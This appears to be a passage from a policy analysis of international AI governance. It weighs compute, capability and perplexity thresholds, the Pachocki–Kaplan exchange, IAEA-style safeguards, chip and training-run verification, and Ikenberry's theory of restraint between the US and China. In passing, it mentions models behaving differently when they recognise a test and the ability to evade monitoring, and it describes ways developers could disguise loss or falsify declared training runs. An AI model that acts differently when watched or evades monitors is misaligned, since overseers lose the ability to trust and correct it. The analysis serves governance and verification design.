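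Training compute is the easiest of these for rivals to agree on. If an American and a Chinese engineer both knew how many chips a developer had used, for how long and at what efficiency, they would reach nearly the same total. They would need to know whether to count failed runs or compute used to generate training data, but a treaty could settle that in advance.

Compute is an unreliable guide to what a model can do. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that governments were basing their laws on the assumption that more pretraining makes models more capable. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Companies were by then turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Caputo also saw signs that progress from pretraining was stalling. That now looks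 less accurate, because OpenAI's pretraining has recently been improving again, but the other methods have remained important.

Compute thresholds can miss models at the frontier. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. California's 2025 frontier AI law applies only above that number. MIRI's draft treaty sets its limit a hundred times lower, which would catch far more models but would also ban new ones no more capable than those already in public use. Any fixed threshold also becomes less effective as training methods improve.

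Tests of capability come closer to what people worry about, and Maas favours rules based on capabilities, but two competent testers can get different results. Even a single tester's result is uncertain. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into one number. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, a score of 154, with an uncertainty range of about 151.5 to 158.4. If a treaty had set a limit of 155, one government could have cited the score to argue that the model was legal, while another could have cited the range to argue that it might well not be.

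Negotiators could reduce such disputes by fixing the tasks, the tools and the number of attempts, and by deciding that only the central estimate counts. The rule would then be precise, but it would be about performance on a test, and developers could train their models for that test. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects them to get better at recognising one.

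### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

To get a measure that would stay useful longer as models improve, Pachocki (2026) proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to set shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts each next piece of a text, on average, and a lower score means better prediction.

For example, a model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and one that always gives it a quarter has a perplexity of 4. Developers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, which they also call pretraining loss. According to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8.

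Under the proposal, developers would commit to "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not pass the first limit until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki's example of such a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He does not specify the first limit, but he expects further transformative capabilities when scores reach roughly 0.68 to 0.70.

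A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued more broadly in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

Perplexity has an advantage over compute. A developer that finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the chips escapes a compute threshold, but its model's perplexity stays the same. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a staff member at the evaluator METR who prefers perplexity to compute alone for this reason, but is not sure it is the right measure for setting the pace of development.

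As a rule between rivals, however, it has a basic problem with units. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and each developer cuts text up differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its score per token. Suppose that two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total surprise of 1,200 units. If one developer cuts the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, they get

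1,200 ÷ 1,300 ≈ 0.92 and 1,200 ÷ 1,700 ≈ 0.71.

The second model would seem to be almost in Pachocki's danger zone and the first nowhere near it.

Measuring loss per character instead of per token would remove this difference, but the parties would still have to agree on the text. Each company now measures loss on its own data, so Kaplan compares the shapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves but not their heights. An American and a Chinese laboratory would need a common passage, presumably in both languages, that neither had seen, and whoever chose it could train a model on it in advance.

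### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but identified three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The most important is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for doing them well. His figures for four OpenAI models, as Faisal reports them, illustrate this drawback, using capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

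| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored twelve points higher. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound.

He also argues, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), that a developer could easily cheat by changing how it trains a model so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as strong. This is plausible because perplexity depends on how confident a model is as well as on whether it is right. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the score does not always favour the more accurate of two models. A developer could therefore train a model to spread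 probability across more words, which would worsen its score even if its first choice for the next word never changed. An inspector who knew that trick could correct for it, but other tricks might be harder to spot.

Kaplan also worries that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

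Kaplan works for OpenAI's competitor, but independent evidence supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about 52% as fast as at the frontier of downloadable reasoning models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, and a cap would give companies a reason to work harder on everything the cap didn't cover.

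These are strong objections to a limit on perplexity alone, but Pachocki did not propose one. He wrote of perplexity "and other measurements", and Kaplan would add three: overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The two men therefore disagree less than the headlines about their exchange suggest. But a rule with several measures must also specify what happens when they conflict, as they do for GPT-4.5 and o3. If the rule stops a model for exceeding any one limit, governments will argue over the least reliable measure. If it stops only models that exceed every limit, a developer can keep a model from being stopped by manipulating a single measure.

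The best option for now is probably to use compute to decide which models need testing, and agreed capability tests to decide what happens to them. Perplexity could flag models trained with little compute that deserve a closer look. This rule would leave some room for disputes, and the two governments would need somewhere to take them.

### Can rivals share rules at all?

Some would say that the choice of unit hardly matters, because the United States and China want different kinds of world. Patrick writes that lasting international orders have always needed some basic consensus on principles of conduct, especially among the most important states, and that the two countries have "dramatically different world order visions". On this view, they would interpret a rule about AI in opposite ways, as they do the law of the sea in the Taiwan Strait.

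During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about almost everything that a world order is for, but they still agreed to limit nuclear tests, missiles and missile defences. One of their agreements, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, shows how much the wording matters.

The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. Soviet officials said for years that it was for tracking spacecraft. In 1989, after a change of leadership, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it violated the treaty. Once the Soviet government conceded what the radar was for, it was clear which rule the radar broke.

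Another part of the treaty dealt with future technologies in looser language. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced that the treaty allowed the development and testing of space-based defences using technologies such as lasers. The Soviet government had always read it as banning them. Both sides knew what the Americans planned to test, so more facts would not have ended the argument.

Rivals with opposed ideas of world order can therefore share particular rules if those rules are narrow and precise, but their differences make them unlikely to share the wide set of rules that Ikenberry found among the industrial democracies after 1945. AI is also a harder subject for rules than radars are, because a radar's location can be marked on a map, while a model's measured capabilities depend on who tests it and how.

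### How the six bodies do

Of the six bodies, the inspection agency in MIRI's draft treaty has the clearest rules, though no government has accepted them. The draft's limits on training and on undeclared chips are numerical, so two governments could apply them in the same way. Its ban on research that would bring superintelligence closer is much less clear, since it might or might not cover a paper on making chips run more efficiently.

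China's World AI Cooperation Organization has clear rules for making decisions, and its technical standards could also be precise, since a file either follows a common format or does not. The organization could therefore do fairly well on shared rules among its 38 founding members. But it creates no such rules between China and the United States, which is not a founding member.

The UN panel and Global Dialogue also have clear procedures, including a limit on how many experts may share a nationality. But they have no rules about what anyone may do with frontier AI, and the panel may not recommend any. The UN bodies are weak on this element, though the panel could still help by giving governments common definitions.

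The network of testing institutes has no rules of conduct either. But its joint tests address the disagreements between testers that make capability limits hard to write, so it is more useful here than its lack of authority suggests. China's absence is a serious weakness, because a method that only America's friends have agreed on would enter any US-China negotiation as an American proposal.

A joint laboratory on the CERN model would have shared rules only for its own members. MAGIC, the version with a worldwide monopoly, fails the test until someone defines the difference between "advanced" AI and narrow systems. The monopoly depends on that distinction, but the proposal does not say how to measure it. A company could train a general model, sell it only to hospitals and call it a medical product, and governments would have no agreed way to judge that claim.

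The US-China dialogue has the right two members for a rule between rivals, but it has achieved the least. The two sides have not agreed on the meaning of its central term, "incident", so neither could establish that the other had wrongly failed to report one. They could improve this fairly easily by listing five or six events that each must report, such as an AI agent breaking into a power station in the other country, and leaving the definition of superintelligence for later.

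## Institutional limits on power

An institution limits a state's power when the state has to obey its decisions even if it would rather not. The limit must be binding, so that members have a duty to comply. It must also be authoritative, so that the institution's decision is final when members disagree about whether one of them has complied.

The limit must also apply to the strongest member. Ikenberry writes that a postwar order begins to take on constitutional features when institutions constrain state power, "including the power of the leading or hegemonic state".

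Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised Ikenberry's book as a first step but doubted that interlocking institutions such as NATO effectively limit a hegemon. His doubt is a good reason to look beyond an institution's charter to cases where it blocked something a powerful member wanted.

Rivals can also restrain a strong state without any institution. Hatz describes a 2025 proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which great powers would deter one another from seeking dominance through superintelligence by threatening to attack the data centres it depends on. In Ikenberry's terms this is order by balance. It would last only as long as the threats remained believable, and it would give weaker countries no protection of their own.

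### Five powers

A body can hold five powers over its members, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest: to report, to inspect, to license, to order a halt, and to punish. A national food inspectorate might have all five. It *reports* when it publishes figures on food poisoning, and *inspects* when its staff check a slaughterhouse's cold store. Its power to *license* means that nobody may open a slaughterhouse without its approval. It *orders a halt* when it closes one that is already running, and *punishes* when it fines the owner for past violations.

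Inspection and licensing differ most while safety is still in dispute. A slaughterhouse subject only to inspection keeps operating until somebody proves it is unsafe, whereas one that needs a license stays closed until its owner proves it is safe. The difference matters a great deal for frontier AI, because a company might finish training a model before a committee holds its first meeting.

A body can also have a strong formal power that it cannot enforce. A slaughterhouse owner obeys a closure order because the police can enforce it, but no international body has police who could close a laboratory in California or Beijing. It therefore matters which members a power covers and who would carry out an order against them.

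### How nuclear safeguards work

The nuclear system begins with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which treats its members unequally. It forbids most of them from acquiring nuclear weapons and requires them to accept safeguards, the IAEA's system for checking that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Each of these states declares what material it has and where. The agency's inspectors then visit, measure the material, compare it with the state's records, and install seals and cameras.

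The IAEA statute provides for inspectors to have access "at all times to all places and data" and to anyone whose job involves nuclear material. The agency's agreements with individual states are narrower. Routine inspections mostly cover declared sites, and a state may decline the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access.

If inspectors find a violation, they report it to the agency's Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors. The Board decides by simple majority whether the state has failed to comply. If so, it must call on the state to correct the violation, and must report the case to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.

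The agency's Board can cut off technical assistance and ask for the return of materials the agency supplied, and two thirds of the members voting in the General Conference can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights. No country can veto these penalties, but they would do little to a country that builds its own reactors and enriches its own uranium.

Only the UN Security Council can order a state to stop an activity or can impose sanctions that all UN members must apply. Either measure needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can block it by voting against it.

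The five permanent members of the UN Security Council are also the states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers. The treaty does not oblige them to accept safeguards. Each has volunteered some civilian facilities for inspection, but their weapons programmes are not covered. Any of them can also veto action by the Council, including sanctions against itself, because the UN Charter makes a party to a dispute abstain only from some votes on peaceful settlement.

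The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2022) counted six cases of non-compliance with nuclear safeguards up to that year, in Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. None of these countries had a veto on the UN Security Council. The IAEA can inspect such countries and report non-compliance, which the Council can halt and punish. In the United States or China, the agency can inspect only the civilian facilities that the government has offered.

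### Iran's two referrals

The Board has reported Iran to the Security Council twice, with very different results. It first did so in 2006, after Iran failed to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared nuclear activities. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council ordered Iran to halt certain activities and, when Iran refused, imposed sanctions in a series of resolutions. Russia and China did not use their power to veto these resolutions.

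The second case began with uranium traces that inspectors found at sites Iran had never declared. After years of unsatisfactory answers, the Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025. In its resolution, which appears in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025), the Board added that the agency could not provide assurance that the programme was exclusively peaceful, and that this raised questions for the Security Council. The next day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States soon joined the bombing.

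Iran then suspended cooperation. It later let inspectors visit some undamaged sites, including the Bushehr power reactor, but kept them out of the bombed ones, arguing that the strikes had made safe access impossible. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% before the attacks (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). That would be enough for ten nuclear weapons if enriched further, but it is unclear how much survived.

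On 9 September 2026 the Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Council. Russia and China voted against but were outvoted. Eight days later they vetoed a Security Council resolution to renew the panel of experts that monitors sanctions on Iran. Eleven members voted in favour and two abstained, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The General Assembly debated the vetoes on 1 October, as it now does after every veto, though Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) explains that such a debate cannot override one.

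PressTV, Iran's state broadcaster, reported in *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026) that the Council met later that month to discuss the Board's referral, over Russian and Chinese objections. The Arms Control Association and Murphy had both judged that the Council was unlikely to act.

Diplomats had foreseen this difficulty when they negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The deal suspended the UN sanctions but included a "snapback". If a participant complained that Iran was not keeping its commitments, the sanctions would return unless the Council voted to continue the relief. Any country with a veto could block that vote and bring the sanctions back, and Iran's friends could not use their vetoes to prevent it. CFJC Today's *UN Security Council votes against lifting Iran 'snapback' sanctions ahead of deadline* describes the procedure as "designed to be veto-proof".

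The snapback mechanism in the Iran nuclear deal partly worked as intended. France, Germany and Britain triggered it in August 2025. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* records that a resolution to extend the sanctions relief won four votes, with nine against. The sanctions then returned. But the snapback did not cover the experts who monitored the sanctions. Their mandate needed an ordinary renewal, which Russia and China vetoed. Any AI treaty that borrowed the idea would have to protect the inspectors' mandate and budget as well as the penalties.

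Iran's case also shows how little the system limits its strongest members. Neither the Board nor the Council had authorised the bombing that put the enrichment plants out of action. American and Israeli strikes started another war in February 2026, and Global Issues reports that vetoes have blocked resolutions to end it.

### What an AI inspectorate would have to check

No treaty yet gives foreign inspectors the right to enter an AI data centre. Inspectors under such a treaty would have to check chips, data centres, training runs, and how companies use their models internally.

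Chips are the easiest to count. Very few factories can make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory and later check that it is where its owner declared. Chips already sold are harder to find, and smugglers move some of them. In 2025 American prosecutors charged several people with illegally sending Nvidia chips to China.

Nvidia announced in December 2025 that it had built software that can estimate which country a chip is in, partly from how long signals take to reach the company's servers. Customers choose whether to install it. It might help against smuggling, but it doesn't show what a chip is doing. China would also have reason to distrust a tool that an American company controls. Its internet regulator had summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged back doors in chips sold to Chinese customers.

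Data centres for frontier training are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. A site with 100,000 H100s needs more than 100 megawatts, about as much as a small city. The sixteen H100s that MIRI's draft treaty would allow outside declared facilities need less than 20 kilowatts, which a small workshop might use, so inspectors could not find such clusters by their power use.

Once inspectors know about a site, they can monitor what enters and leaves it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that both sides do this jointly for everything, especially chips. It rates this as highly feasible within two years and cites the START treaty on American and Soviet nuclear missiles as a precedent. Inspectors could also install their own cameras to check that nobody removes, adds or alters chips. Energy use is less reliable evidence, particularly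 where a data centre mixes old and new chips or AI chips with other kinds.

Monitoring a facility's entrances does not show what its chips are computing. Chips that answer customers' questions can be used to train a prohibited model later the same day. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would let its technical body restrict the connections between chips, because ordinary training requires far more communication between them than answering questions does.

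Suppose, for example, that groups of chips can exchange only one gigabit a second. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 1.6 × 10^13 bits. In ordinary training, the groups would have to exchange roughly that much after every update, which would take

1.6 × 10^13 ÷ 10^9 = 16,000 seconds,

or about four and a half hours. A training run of 100,000 updates would spend some fifty years waiting for data. A customer's question, at a few thousand bytes, would get through almost instantly.

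Better training methods could weaken this limit. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind trained small language models with DiLoCo, a method in which groups of chips communicated 500 times less. If it worked equally well for the trillion-parameter model, the wait would fall from fifty years to about five weeks. Reinforcement learning is another problem because a model spends much of that stage producing answers, which looks a lot like serving customers from the outside.

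To check a *training run* directly, researchers have proposed that developers save copies of a model at regular intervals and record the data used between them. Inspectors could then repeat a few randomly chosen stretches and see whether they get nearly the same result. If a developer had divided a run into 1,000 stretches and falsified 50 of them, inspectors who repeated 60 would miss every false one with a probability of about

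0.95^60 ≈ 0.05.

Inspectors would have a 95% chance of catching the developer while using about 6% of the original computation. However, they can only repeat a run that somebody has declared, and they would need the model and its data, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. The two governments might do the checking on a sealed set of computers that both had examined and that released only a pass or a fail, but they would first have to trust the computers.

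The use of models inside companies is the hardest to check. A company can use a new model for its own AI research months before the public hears of it. Inspectors would want usage records and private interviews with employees. The IAEA statute similarly gives inspectors access to people who handle nuclear material. But the company keeps the records, and a model doing forbidden research may use the same chips and software as one doing permitted work, such as fixing the payroll system.

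Under MIRI's draft, if the technical body decided that it could not be sure how someone was using AI hardware, the owner would have to switch it off, and inspectors or other approved methods would continually verify that it stayed off. The IAEA has no such power to order a halt on the basis of doubt. This power would make cheating much harder, but in the early years, while verification was still poor, it could also shut down many data centres that were doing nothing wrong.

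### Where the nuclear comparison holds and where it breaks

The comparison works best for physical inputs. Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are difficult to make, and large quantities of either need conspicuous facilities. Declarations, seals, cameras and surprise visits could be useful for both.

Nuclear-style inspection works much less well once a model has been trained. Inspectors can weigh the uranium that enters and leaves a plant to detect whether any is missing, but a trained model can be copied without anything going missing. The trillion-parameter model in the example above would fit on a portable drive. Uranium also leaves traces, which is how inspectors learned about Iran's undeclared sites years later. A developer who deletes the records of a training run may leave no comparable evidence.

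AI could also allow a much faster breakout, a rapid move from apparent compliance to a forbidden capability. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of weapons-usable uranium or plutonium within about a month, if nobody has irradiated it in a reactor. At the rate used earlier for H100s, a data centre with 100,000 of them would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations in

10^24 ÷ (10^5 × 4 × 10^14) = 25,000 seconds,

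or about seven hours. Monthly visits would be useless against that. Inspectors would need to monitor the site continuously, and someone would need the authority to turn off the power the same day.

The political difference is at least as important as the technical ones. The NPT mainly restricts countries without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agreement would have to restrict the two countries that are ahead. In work included in Hatz's review, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. They also conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the earlier Baruch Plan because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance.

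An AI agency that copied the NPT too closely could fail Ikenberry's test even if its inspections worked perfectly. If the United States and China inspected everyone else's data centres and exempted their own, the agency would increase the returns to power by making their lead more secure.

Cold War arms control is a better model for limits on the leaders, because each superpower let the other inspect it. From 1988 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah. Neither government gave a third party the power to punish it. If one cheated, the other could publicise the violation and stop observing the limits itself. The United States and China would probably accept at most a similar arrangement for AI, with intrusive inspection and hardly any common punishment. Inspection would at least give each of them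 evidence beyond the other's word. That matters because *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) finds that American promises not to exploit a decisive lead in AI would be hard to make believable.

### What the six bodies can do to the strongest states

| Body | Strongest power over the United States | Strongest power over China |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | To report | To report |
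| Network of testing institutes | To report, if the American institute agrees | None, since China is not a member |
| Inspection agency (MIRI draft), if adopted | To order a halt | To order a halt |
| Joint laboratory | CERN model: none. MAGIC, if adopted: to order a halt, through member governments | The same |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | None | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | None | None of the five, though members can outvote China |

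The UN panel is the only existing body of the six that can report on both countries without their permission. But it sees only what companies and governments choose to disclose, so it is likely to know least about the most advanced systems.

The network of institutes has no authority over its American member. The European Union can fine American and Chinese providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking its rules. But that power belongs to the EU, not the network, and it does not cover what a foreign government does with AI at home.

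The inspection agency in MIRI's draft would come much closer to limiting the strongest states than any existing body, but it has the same weakness as the IAEA. If inspectors told the United States to switch off a data centre and the president refused, the other members would have to decide how to respond, and only China might be strong enough to impose an effective penalty. The agency would have authority over both countries as long as each feared the other's reaction more than it wanted the forbidden model.

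A *joint laboratory* on the CERN model does not limit anyone outside it. MAGIC's ban on outside development would severely limit both countries if they joined, but each country's own government would enforce it. The ban would also create a new need for limits, because whoever controlled the world's only advanced AI laboratory would have more power than any company has now. The proposal does not specify how members would vote, so it is unclear whether they could restrain the laboratory.

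The *US-China channel* lets each government warn the other but gives neither any of the five powers. The two governments could add a modest limit by agreeing to answer each other's questions about a suspected incident within 24 hours and to allow a joint visit if an answer is unsatisfactory.

China has no veto in the World AI Cooperation Organization, so the other members could adopt a technical standard that China opposed, but they could not vote to inspect a Chinese laboratory or delay a Chinese model. The United States has no obligations to the organization because it is not a member.

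## Why a leading power would accept limits, and when it would refuse

Nobody can force the United States or China to accept limits on AI, so an international body can restrain them only with their consent. Ikenberry's theory of strategic restraint explains why a leading state might consent. The theory makes assumptions about what the leader expects, what other states fear and what institutions can do, and a bargain over limits may fail if any of these assumptions is wrong.

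### Ikenberry's argument

In Ikenberry's argument, lock-in attracts a leading power because it expects its advantage to fade. He describes a state that has just won a major war as "sitting on a declining power base", a phrase that Henry Nau quotes in *Institutionalized Disagreement* (2002), an exchange of letters with Robert Jervis and Randall Schweller about *After Victory*. A state that expected to stay ahead forever would not have this reason to accept limits.

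Because weaker states fear domination and abandonment, the leader can offer them reassurance in exchange for something it wants. A state that felt safe would give nothing in return. In 1949, for example, a Dutch minister could reasonably worry both that the United States would dictate Dutch policy and that American troops would go home and leave the Netherlands to face the Soviet Union.

Institutions then have to make the leader's restraint believable. *The nature and sources of liberal international order* (Deudney and Ikenberry, 1999) describes "co-binding", in which states lock one another into institutions that constrain all of them. A leader that has put its officers into a joint command and its trade under common rules can still break its word, but it loses more by doing so, and its partners are likely to get some warning.

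If all this holds, both sides can gain. But each must also prefer the bargain to its best alternative, which may be very good for a leading state.

### Two conditions and the bargain of 1945

Ikenberry argues that such a bargain is more likely when there is a large disparity of power after the war and when the states are democracies. A very strong leader has more to offer in return for lasting commitments, and weaker states have more reason to want its power restrained. Democracy matters, he thinks, because institutions bind democracies more firmly than they bind other states.

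Ikenberry uses three settlements to support this. In 1815 Britain led, but most other powers were monarchies that could not make binding commitments, and a proposed general guarantee of security failed. Tsar Alexander's foreign policy was so personal and eccentric that Russia's promises depended largely on his opinion at the time. In 1919 the main Western powers were democracies and a bargain was within reach. He blames its failure mostly on Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness and the poor use of American power, along with conflicts among the allies.

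Both conditions were strongest in 1945. The United States was further ahead than Britain had been in 1815, and its main partners in Western Europe were democracies that badly wanted a commitment from it. NATO, founded in 1949, gave them joint military planning and an international command. Lord Ismay, its first secretary general, reportedly said the alliance's purpose was to keep the "Russians out, the Germans down, and the Americans in". It dealt with both the neighbours' fear of Germany and everyone's fear that the Americans would leave.

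The American political system also helped, according to Deudney and Ikenberry. Power in Washington was divided among many offices, and much of the policy debate was public. A French diplomat could usually hear about an American plan early and, if he disliked it, lobby the State Department, members of Congress and the press. Allies could therefore influence the United States without forming a coalition against it.

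The order survived the Soviet collapse, which Ikenberry considers important evidence. Balance-of-power theories predicted that once their common enemy was gone, the allies would drift apart or combine against the one remaining superpower, but they did neither in the 1990s.

### The realist objections

Critics have asked whether the institutions actually restrained the leading power. In *The Rules-Based International Order*, Trachtenberg (2025) compares Ikenberry's claims about NATO with the historical record. He accepts that the alliance strengthened the American commitment to Europe and so eased the fear of abandonment, but he finds much less evidence that it limited what the United States could do.

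For example, during the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1962, American officials planned with Britain and France for the possibility that the Soviet Union would cut off access to the city. The United States was prepared to act alone if they refused, and had set up its own military command in Europe partly for that purpose.

The Europeans did sometimes stop the Americans. In 1954 France refused to ratify a treaty for a common European army, and the Eisenhower administration had to accept an alternative. But Trachtenberg attributes this to ordinary politics. The United States could not build a counterweight to the Soviet Union without the Europeans, so it had to listen to them, whatever NATO's procedures were. He also doubts that the two sides struck a bargain. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, thought the Americans were in Europe for their own reasons and that Europeans owed them nothing for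 it.

If Trachtenberg's objection is right, a leading power accepts limits when it needs something the other side can withhold. The main thing the United States needs from China in AI is that it hold back too, so an agreement has to be able to secure that.

Schweller objects more generally that institutions "cannot be both autonomous and capable of binding strong states", as Nau quotes him. In his view, an institution can bind weak states if a strong state controls it, but it cannot bind a strong state that does not control it. He thinks the allies stayed with the United States after the Cold War because they trusted it not to attack or exploit them, and that the institutions lasted because of this trust.

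Jervis agrees that institutions rarely stop a great power once its leaders have decided to break the rules. But he thinks institutions can affect what those leaders want and are able to do long beforehand. Germany has no nuclear weapons today partly because NATO met many of West Germany's needs for security and status decades ago. Early tariff agreements increased trade, which created more businesses that wanted trade and helped make the stronger World Trade Organization possible.

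Schweller replied that if Jervis is right, states should break with their institutions less and less often, even while the leading state declines. American conduct since 2025 is evidence against that prediction, although two years of one government's behaviour cannot settle the matter. Jervis's defence is also less helpful for AI than for NATO, because habits and supportive businesses take decades to grow, and an agreement on frontier AI might have to restrain its members within months.

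Ikenberry conceded some points after the Iraq War. He reassessed the book again in *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), which describes the first Trump administration's policy as a "radical assault" on the order. Trachtenberg also notes that Ikenberry's later books put less emphasis on the moment after a war and describe order-building as a "rolling" process. This change makes the theory easier to apply to AI, since there will be no peace conference at which to set limits on it.

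### American credibility since 2025

In a February 2026 interview with Maben (2026), published as *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0*, Ikenberry said that a collapse of the order had become more likely. He thought the Trump administration was trying to dismantle it. He expected other governments to keep distrusting the United States after Trump leaves office, because they now know that voters can bring back a president like him.

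This weakens the democratic condition where it used to be strongest. Democracies make believable promises partly because their leaders cannot easily break them. A foreign government can plan around an agreement beyond a president's term if leaving it requires Congress, but a successor can cancel an agreement joined by executive order on the first day in office.

*The Future of Global Governance and World Order* (Leeds, Mosley and colleagues, 2025) introduces fifteen essays. Some of the contributors argue that polarisation and weaker checks on the president have made American commitments less consistent, and that even a future government that wanted to lead might find it hard. Carson, Metz and Poast argue that allies who have faced demands to spend more on defence or give up territory will look for other arrangements and may become less willing to support American operations.

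Other contributors expect more continuity. Invernizzi and Dür point out that the United States has wavered on free trade before, and expect trade to return mostly to common rules. Ikenberry calls international institutions "very hard to kill". He notes that leaving NATO would take an act of Congress, although a president can hollow out the alliance without leaving it. He proposes that Congress take back powers over tariffs and security and limit what a president can do by executive order.

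An AI agreement would be a harder test of this than most treaties. A president who wanted to resume a forbidden training run would need only a few months and a cooperative company, and might finish before Congress held a hearing.

### The United States and China

In 1945, officials in London and Paris knew which country had come out of the war strongest. No war has settled which of the two leading countries in AI is stronger, so officials in both can believe that they will win.

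Whether a leading power accepts limits depends most on whether it expects its advantage to fade. Some people think advanced AI could bring a "decisive strategic advantage", which Patell and Guest define as the ability to get one's way by every means of power and to keep that position indefinitely. A government that expected to have this advantage would not need to accept limits as insurance against decline.

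Some people in American politics already talk this way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and cites a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first.

There are good reasons to doubt that such a lead would last. Rendall and colleagues report James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect other countries' nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence, and the view of others that spies would soon steal the leader's discoveries. Patell and Guest note that a decisive advantage would require several demanding technical conditions to be met at the same time. But a president who expects a permanent victory will refuse a bargain just as firmly even if that expectation is wrong.

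Ikenberry's account of the weaker side's fears fits China only partly. China has reason to fear American domination but not abandonment, because it has never depended on American protection. The United States can therefore offer it only half of what it offered Western Europe. China can also respond to its fear without a bargain, by racing, stealing the technology or, in the case that worries Patell and Guest most, attacking before the United States gets too far ahead. Ikenberry's argument works better for Japan or Germany, because they could fear both being dominated by American AI and losing access to it. They might accept American rules in return for secure access.

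Neither of Ikenberry's two conditions holds between the United States and China, because the two countries are fairly close in AI and China is not a democracy. Nau suggests that the real condition is whether governments share ideas about what makes rule legitimate. He points out that the conservative monarchies of Austria, Prussia and Russia built a significant institution, the Holy Alliance, after 1815. If he is right, autocracies with similar ideas can cooperate more easily, but the United States and China do not share such ideas. The narrow limits of Cold War arms control are a more encouraging precedent.

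### Why American restraint is hard to believe

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince China that it would not use powerful AI to threaten China's survival. They identify two problems that ordinary diplomacy does not solve.

The *power shift* problem is that penalties can become trivial. Suppose the United States agreed to pay China $500 billion if it broke its promise. That is a very large sum today, but it might be small if AI systems had made the United States several times richer. Those systems might also have made it impossible for anyone to collect the money.

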